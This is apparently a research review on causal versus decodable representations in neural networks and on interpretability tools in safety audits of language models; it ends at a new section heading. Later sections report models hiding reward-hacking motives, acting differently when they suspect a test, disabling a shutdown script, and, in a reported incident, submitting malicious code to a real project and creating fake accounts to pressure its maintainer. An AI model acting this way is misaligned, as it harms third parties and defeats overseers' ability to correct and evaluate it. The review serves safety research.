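Amnesic probing starts from information that a probe can find, so it cannot reveal an influential representation that the probe misses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) looked for such representations, and also for ones that a probe can read but that have little influence on the output. They studied a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. A vision transformer keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the output classifier uses only this token. The network counted perfectly on new images.

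Huang and Chang made pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. They copied a token from one run into the same layer of the other and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Layers | Patch tokens that contain objects | CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Probe accuracy low; adding or removing an object's token changes the count | Probe accuracy low; patching has no effect |
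| Middle | Probe accuracy still limited; patching an object present in both images changes the count | Probe accuracy above 90 percent; patching has no effect |
| Final | Probe accuracy above 90 percent; patching has no effect | Probe accuracy high; patching changes the count |

The result in the middle layers is surprising because the probe could not read the total there, yet copying the square's token still changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Both images contain the square, so the copy added no object. The token may carry only part of the total, or carry it in a form that a linear probe misses. An example with three objects supports the first explanation. Copying the rectangle's token into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

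The inactive tokens are less surprising. By the end of the network, the patch tokens have little or no chance to affect the CLS token, so they must become inert even if they contain the count. Patching a middle-layer CLS token may have no effect because later layers update it from the unpatched objects. Its information may still be useful in an ordinary run, where the CLS token and the objects agree. Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one network on one artificial task.

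### Splitting a probe into features

A single probe may combine features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a published probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations h into 16,384 patterns d with strengths f. If w is the probe's list of weights, its output is roughly:

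w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

The term w · dᵢ measures how closely a pattern aligns with the probe. The pattern's contribution is this alignment multiplied by the pattern's strength, so a pattern with an alignment of 2 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.2, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 4 adds 2.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the patterns in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in it. Only about 12 percent of the top patterns were on both lists. They then removed sets of 16 patterns and measured how many answers flipped and how much the probe's output changed relative to its original size.

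| Patterns removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The patterns best aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as far as the shared patterns did, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to a pattern's effect on the model. The probe was still informative, because the patterns chosen by their actual contribution flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction did (18.1 percent).

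The separation is a matter of degree, though. When the researchers chose the patterns on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing the shared patterns flipped 12.2 percent of answers and removing the probe-only patterns flipped 8.5 percent. The comparison with random patterns is also too easy, because most patterns in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, so removing 16 at random changes almost nothing. The contrast between the shared and the best-aligned patterns is more convincing, because removing the shared set flipped more answers while taking away a smaller part of the activations (5.7 percent of their length, compared with 13.9 percent).

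Removing the shared patterns did not make the model honest. In one test, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. An intervention can show that patterns affect a model's answers without showing that they control whether it tells the truth.

### How interventions can mislead

The random patterns illustrate a general problem with controls. If an intervention produces activations that no real input would produce, the output may change because the later layers are handling something unfamiliar. Removing random directions is a good test for this, but the control should remove as many directions as the original intervention and change the activations by as much. Researchers can also check that the output remains normal, as it did in the test with Gemma, where every answer was still a valid "True" or "False".

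A better replacement for zero is often a value from a closely matched input. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair an image with a copy that lacks one cue, such as a photograph of a bird with its original background removed or replaced. At each layer, they copy the activations at the cue's location from the second run into the first. They measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

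W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, W is 3/4, meaning the replacement removed three quarters of the cue's effect. The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but little in late layers, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations by then. A researcher who tried only a late layer might wrongly conclude that the cue didn't matter.

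*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports another null result that depended on where the intervention took place. Yıldırım combined the sizes of one image's activations in ResNet-50 with the signs of another's. This had almost no effect after a block's final step, the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so leaves no negative signs to swap. When Yıldırım swapped the signs just before the ReLU, the prediction followed the image that supplied them in up to 88 percent of cases. The remedy in both studies is to repeat an intervention at many points before treating a lack of effect as evidence.

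Backup components can also hide an effect. Suppose a component adds 3 to a category's score, and a later component adds 2 whenever the first is missing. Ablating the first lowers the score by only 1. A researcher can detect this by repeating the ablation while holding the later component at its value from the intact run, which lowers the score by the full 3. The drop of 3 measures what the component normally contributes, while the drop of 1 is more useful for predicting what the model will do without it.

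Removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can make the rest linearly decodable. Researchers can detect this by training new probes on the later layers.

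The opposite error is to remove other information along with the target. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the removed property as an explicit label and retraining the output layer. Word-prediction accuracy returned to 97 percent when the property was coarse part of speech, so losing that property could explain the damage. It reached only 74 percent for grammatical relations, so the removal must have destroyed something else too. Retraining with the extra labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing was missing, so the test slightly understates how much other information was lost. For images, researchers could also check that texture is as decodable after removing shape as it was before.

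### Dormant pathways

Patching a direction can succeed even when the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is:

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

In ordinary runs, only the third unit affects the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. This happens because the difference in the disconnected unit switches on the dormant one, but it can look as if the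 patch had found where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model that had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction the model uses to represent which name came first, then patched it to make the model prefer "John". The score below is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, and a score over 100 means the patch reverses that preference on average. The "usable part" of a direction leaves out whatever the layer's outgoing weights cancel.

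| Patched activations | Reduction in preference | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in a layer of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the usable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the signal between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the usable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the first direction eliminated most of its effect, but doing the same to the direction in the signal between layers reduced its effect only slightly. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a direction's effect with and without its disconnected part as a test for dormant pathways.

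Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are simply facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Keeping only its usable part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct explanation fails the test.

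This counterexample depends on the length of the direction. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but the usable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is less than half as long as the original. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5. The usable part of the misleading direction gives the same output, because the two parts are identical once rescaled. Since the small network has only one output, the rescaled test cannot distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one in that network.

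The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues note that patching the suspicious direction changed at most 4.2 percent of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They had often found directions that did much better in their own work, with about 85 percent success in one study of another language model. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of 46.7 percent important even if few predictions change, because several components usually share a task and three such shifts would be enough to reverse the answer.

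Patching the whole layer is a simpler control that avoids much of this disagreement. This patch includes the suspicious direction, yet it slightly strengthened the right answer. Either the layer does not normally pass on the order of the names, or it contains two signals that cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely. If patching the whole component also works, then a successful patch along one direction is much stronger evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

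### Causal tests of shape and texture

In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report the closest existing test of shape and texture in a classifier. In trained versions of AlexNet and VGG-16, they kept only the strongest activations of each pattern detector across the image, set the rest to zero, and recorded the networks' own classifications of conflict images. Keeping 10 or 20 percent of the activations raised shape bias to at least the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison, without retraining.

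They also generated images to match the internal statistics of VGG-16 but left out the strongest activations. Most of the structure disappeared and the texture remained. Together, the two results suggest that texture answers depend on many weak activations. The results are weaker evidence about shape, because Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of pruning raised shape bias but had no effect on the anagram score. Silencing 80 or 90 percent of the activations is also a drastic change, so its effect needs to be compared with that of equally large changes that don't single out the weak activations.

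The best causal evidence about arrangement comes from an experiment in which Doshi and colleagues restricted the exchange of information between patches in DINOv2. The same restriction had less effect on the transformer trained with labels, which was already much worse at the anagrams. In both networks, distant patches influenced each other most in the middle layers.

Yıldırım's other experiments concern the position of patterns within ResNet-50. A Fourier transform describes a grid of activations as a sum of waves, and the phase of each wave determines where its peaks fall. When Yıldırım swapped phases between two images near the second block, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phases in about 70 percent of cases. This effect faded in later blocks. Just before the final pooling step, when he swapped only each detector's average over the image, the prediction followed the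 image that supplied the averages in 93 percent of cases. Yıldırım connects these results to the difference in texture bias between CNNs and transformers. However, he used ordinary photographs, where shape and texture indicate the same object, so the swapped information could have come from either cue.

Other studies identify components that researchers could test. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) finds the phrases that best match the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between image patches. For one head, most of these phrases concern the number of people in the picture. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) matches components of several transformers with colors, textures, locations and shapes, using phrases such as "furry texture" and "circular shape". This second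 study covers only what the last few layers contribute directly to the output, and it does not settle whether particular directions are strongly associated with one property.

No published experiment appears to remove separately identified shape and texture components from an ImageNet classifier and then measure the classifier's own answers. Islam and colleagues removed shape and texture neurons but tested a newly trained readout instead of the original classifier. The experiment would be fairly simple in the pooled layer of ResNet-50, because only a linear classifier follows it. No later components could compensate for the removal, and researchers could calculate its effect on every class score exactly.

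Researchers would first need conflict images made from many sources, with some objects and textures held out. For each pair of categories, they could subtract the average pooled activations for one shape from those for the other, with the textures balanced, and do the same for texture. The study of Gemma suggests that differences in activations are a better starting point than a probe's weights. They would then remove the shape subspace, the texture subspace, and random subspaces that change the activations by the same amount. They would also patch each subspace between images that differ in only one cue.

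Another check is to examine the classifier's weights. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 class scores from the 2,048 averages in its pooled layer, so changes to that layer along at least 1,048 independent directions cannot affect any score. If the shape differences lie mostly in those directions, a probe could read shape from the pooled layer even though the classifier barely used it.

Researchers should collect the model's answers to both conflict images and ordinary photographs because, as Jiang and colleagues argue, preference and reliance are separate questions. In the example with two activations, removing shape leaves "elephant" as the answer to the conflict image. But in a photograph where the texture fits a cat and an elephant equally well, t is zero, and removing shape reduces the cat's lead from 1 to 0. If ResNet-50 works like this, removing shape will lower its accuracy on photographs more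 than random removal does, while its answers to conflict images will still mostly follow texture. If removing shape does no more damage than random removal in either test, the shape information that Hermann and colleagues decoded before pooling has little influence on the answers through the pooled directions tested. The researchers would then have to repeat the removal in earlier layers, where shape might still help the network compute other features.

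## Internal and behavioral evidence in audits of language models

A language model that declines a harmful action in a safety test could be responding to the harm or to signs that it is being tested. If it relied on the signs of a test, it might not decline in ordinary use. Auditors face a similar problem when an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat, because shape and fur indicate the same answer and the label doesn't show which one the classifier used.

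Developers look for such problems before they release a model and publish their findings in a document called a system card. Behavioral tests alone may not be enough to find them, because a model can represent that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. Interpretability tools might detect that representation, but it is harder to show that it caused the good behavior. A recent study tested how much the tools help answer causal questions of this kind.

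### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviors whose causes researchers can check. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max and then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, only 1 answer in 30 was wrong, which showed that the error relied on the misleading names.

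CHIVE, the system that found this case, searches for others automatically. An investigator model reads 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviors. It then edits the prompt to test possible causes and measures how often the behavior occurs in 30 new answers. Each edit yields the claim that making it would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. The edit to randomNum changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about it counts as true.

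Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. As a baseline, it had only the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five queries with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words
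- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active patterns with a short label for each

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including results from two other predictor models.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
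|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of queries. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

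The predictors changed their estimates in response to the tools, sometimes in the wrong direction. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required the chatbot to answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that write text and models that only encode it, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video platform Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, and the predictor lowered its estimated probability that the default setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, although the setting did matter.

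Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's output to find out why it did not help more. The descriptions usually included both the prompt feature and the behavior, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the baseline's predictions raised the score by only 0.001. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

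This is another example of the gap between decodability and causal use. An activation can contain "min and max" and "a range from 2 to 9" without any record of how the first led to the second. The study allowed only tools that read activations, because changing them could have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Its results are therefore evidence about reading activations, not about intervening on them.

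The design may also favor the baseline. The investigator is a language model that reads the conversation and tests the causes it can think of, so the claims mostly concern causes that such a reader would consider, and rarely ones visible only in the activations. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. But a tool that reliably identified causes should still have scored above 0.81.

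### Describing activations in words

The case for these tools rests largely on audits of models with hidden problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An NLA consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second turns the text back into an activation h′. Training rewards the pair for making h′ close to h. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture, which was 60% to 80% in the study.

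This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. Later training kept the style of these summaries. The descriptions often contain false details. For example, an NLA described a text on Korean historical records and named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighboring words.

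The objective may also lead an NLA to omit features that the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks that computed a hard feature perfectly, although it explained only about 5 percent of the variation in a layer. A description could leave out such a feature and still score 0.95, so its absence from an NLA's output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers used other methods to check what the NLA suggested. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

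In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and a separate method for tracing the influence of internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

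Karvonen and colleagues doubt that discoveries like these required the NLA. They described four behaviors from the NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. For every behavior, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60 percent of attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 ranked the published cause first in 9 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 in 3 of 10. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which could have made guessing easier. Auditors with three plausible hypotheses also have to choose among them, and if the NLA's output mentions Russian unprompted, they have a reason to check that hypothesis first.

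### Why the tools did better on a planted problem

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to satisfy 47 of these preferences and conceal why. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

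Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. But when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, ordinary searches worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not help agents find many more of the individual preferences. The text produced by NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it did mention some of the preferences.

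Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain the difference between this success and their own negative result. A conversation about an omelette gives no reason to mention biased reward models, so a description that mentions them stands out. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, but the predictor lacked the connection between that cause and the error.

Evaluation awareness has something in common with both cases. A scenario about an office seldom mentions that it is a safety test, so if "safety test" appears in a tool's description, the tool has probably detected something that the text does not state. But the claim that a model behaved well *because* it represented a test is causal, and CHIVE gives no reason to trust the tools on causal claims. In a summary of their study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that system cards often imply such claims. For example, a report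 that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, confirming them by changing the prompt or the activations.

### What a rate of unspoken awareness measures

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model in an office learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of the model's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

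To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent.

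They applied this to 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards. The rate of awareness was above 5 percent in ten of them, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, two of 50 transcripts of real programming work (4 percent) counted as aware, both from conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for ordinary work could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation that barely exceeds 5 percent may not differ from ordinary use.

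The rule that one description in 50 is enough has a large effect on the result. If each description has a probability p of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n descriptions does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.7 percent, a transcript counts as aware 7 percent of the time with 10 descriptions, 30 percent with 50 and 75 percent with 200. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reports a rate of about 29 percent for unspoken evaluation awareness. This figure is comparable only with rates from similar transcripts and the same counting rule, and it doesn't measure how sure the model was that it was in a test. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response and the 50 tokens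 usually fell outside it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons, and they made several to check the method. The rate was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something like a suspicion of being tested, but they do not show whether that suspicion affects what the model does. For example, a model might recognize the exam format of chemistry questions and still give the same answers it would have given a chemist.

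### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can test that influence. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data each variable holds) more often when a cue indicated a test than when the model appeared to be in real use. They therefore knew in advance that its behavior depended on the cue. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code during tests as it would in deployment. They had derived the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so the direction could not simply have encoded the trained behavior.

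This is strong evidence that steering can reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, at least in a model built to behave differently when it does. But type hints are harmless and unrelated to values. In a safety test, a direction that suppresses the concept of a test might also suppress the recognition of harm.

Anthropic faced this difficulty when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit in 2025. According to the system card, weakening representations related to tests made the model misbehave more often in some scenarios. One explanation is that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test. But consider two hypothetical models, in which h is the strength of "this is harmful" and e is the strength of "this is a test":

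- Model A declines if h + e is at least 2.
- Model B declines if h is at least 1 and ignores e.

Suppose h is 1.5 and e is 1, so both models decline. If steering lowers e to 0 and leaves h unchanged, model A misbehaves and model B does not. If the same steering also lowers h to 0.9, both misbehave, even though model B's good behavior never depended on the test. An auditor who saw only that misbehavior increased could not tell the two models apart.

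Research on other models suggests that this is a practical problem, because steering along a direction can change more than its label describes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, tried nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Four came from system cards for Claude models, but only one of those transferred, a contrast between fiction and reality, and it changed harmful behavior along with evaluation awareness. A new method could raise or lower awareness and reduced harm at every strength, so lowering awareness in that model did not have to increase harm. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b toward sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it toward scheming.

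The Sonnet 4.5 results are still a warning sign, because they show that the model's good behavior was not robust to this change in its activations. To attribute the change in behavior to evaluation awareness, auditors would need to show that the steered model still recognized the harm and that equally large changes in unrelated directions had less effect. It also matters whether a model states its awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in a model trained to behave differently in tests, one direction increased test-like behavior without a matching increase in statements about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open-weight models, using a probe to measure awareness in their representations and a grading model to measure it separately in what they write.

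### Telling a model that its target is real

Researchers can also leave the activations alone and edit what the model reads, as they would edit a photograph. A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave them an unusually serious reason to do so. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the model's usual cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*,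 2026). No harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a simulated character. If it attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so the model's actions couldn't affect anyone.

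The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

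The explicit instruction is a valuable control because, if nothing in the summary had affected the model's behavior, the clarifications' failure to do so would have meant little. Mythos 5 evidently processed the summary, since a direct ban changed its actions and the clarifications changed its answers, but information about the maintainer did not change its actions. When Tartaglini and colleagues whitened the background of conflict images in steps, ResNet-50's shape bias rose sharply. With Mythos 5, the researchers also strengthened a cue in steps, but the model's behavior stayed the same.

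The comparison with images isn't exact. Whitening a background removes its texture, whereas telling a model that a person is real only gives it evidence, which it may discount. The direct questions only partly address this worry. Somewhat like a probe, they show that the model can derive the right answer from the summary, but not that it uses this answer during the task. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models sometimes attacked in circumstances where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.

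Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue the task. If so, the claim that the maintainer was simulated was more a result of the attack plan than a cause of it. An interpretability tool might then have correctly detected "this person is simulated" inside the model. An auditor who took that to be the cause of the attack would have expected the clarifications to work.

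### When newer models behave better

AISI also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of this apparent improvement in Anthropic's later models comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test, because the later models considered much more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs.

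These results also show that evaluation awareness includes different suspicions. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody, which makes misbehavior more likely, while a model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better. A single rate or steering direction that combines both suspicions could therefore hide two opposite effects. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in four other incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was in fact online. Models sometimes make the same mistake without such prompting. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its model stated it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic.

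AISI's investigation relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may leave out what matters. A next experiment could steer Opus 5.5 away from suspecting an alignment test in these same scenarios, without changing whether it believes the internet is real or recognizes the harm. If it began to attack, much of its apparent improvement would depend on that suspicion. If it still declined to attack, that would be evidence for better values, as long as a separate check confirmed that the steering had removed the suspicion.

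## How to resolve a conflict between internal and behavioral evidence

Suppose a probe finds a feature inside a model, but behavioral tests don't show that the model relies on it. Some researchers would trust the behavioral tests, because they think an internal finding matters only if it predicts what the model does. Others would reply that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so researchers have to look inside the model to see which one it has. Many hold that both kinds of evidence are necessary.

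### The case for behavior

People who ask what a model relies on usually want to know what it will do, and an internal finding doesn't help them if it changes no prediction about the model's answers. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) also argues that findings about a model's internals are hard to translate into descriptions of its behavior that hold across tasks and environments. The paper still gives interpretability the role of explaining how a model produces the patterns that behavioral tests identify. In Karvonen and colleagues' audit study, tools that read activations did not improve predictions about edited prompts, which is another reason to test internal findings against behavior.

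Google DeepMind's interpretability team has built a research program on a similar idea. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a safety goal. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. The first group can then check the answer.

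The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few patterns, but it could not tell how small the error had to be for them to be useful. Proxy tasks were a clearer test. The team had predicted that probes built on these patterns would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

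Sometimes the team didn't need internal evidence. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving math problems that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence that a clear instruction prevents the behavior, but weaker evidence that confusion caused it, since a firm order might also override a real tendency to resist.

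Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that only catches statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. In their main example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea of being tested, and its measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0 to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues treat the higher rate as a corrected measurement, but this task has a related problem, because nobody knows the true rate to check it against.

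Critics object to the program for a different reason. A commenter on the post argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the program "quietly broken". Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already do. This dispute is mostly about which projects are worth starting. Anyone who claims that a model uses a particular feature still has to test the claim, and Nanda and colleagues accept a test of any falsifiable prediction that follows from it.

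### The case for looking inside

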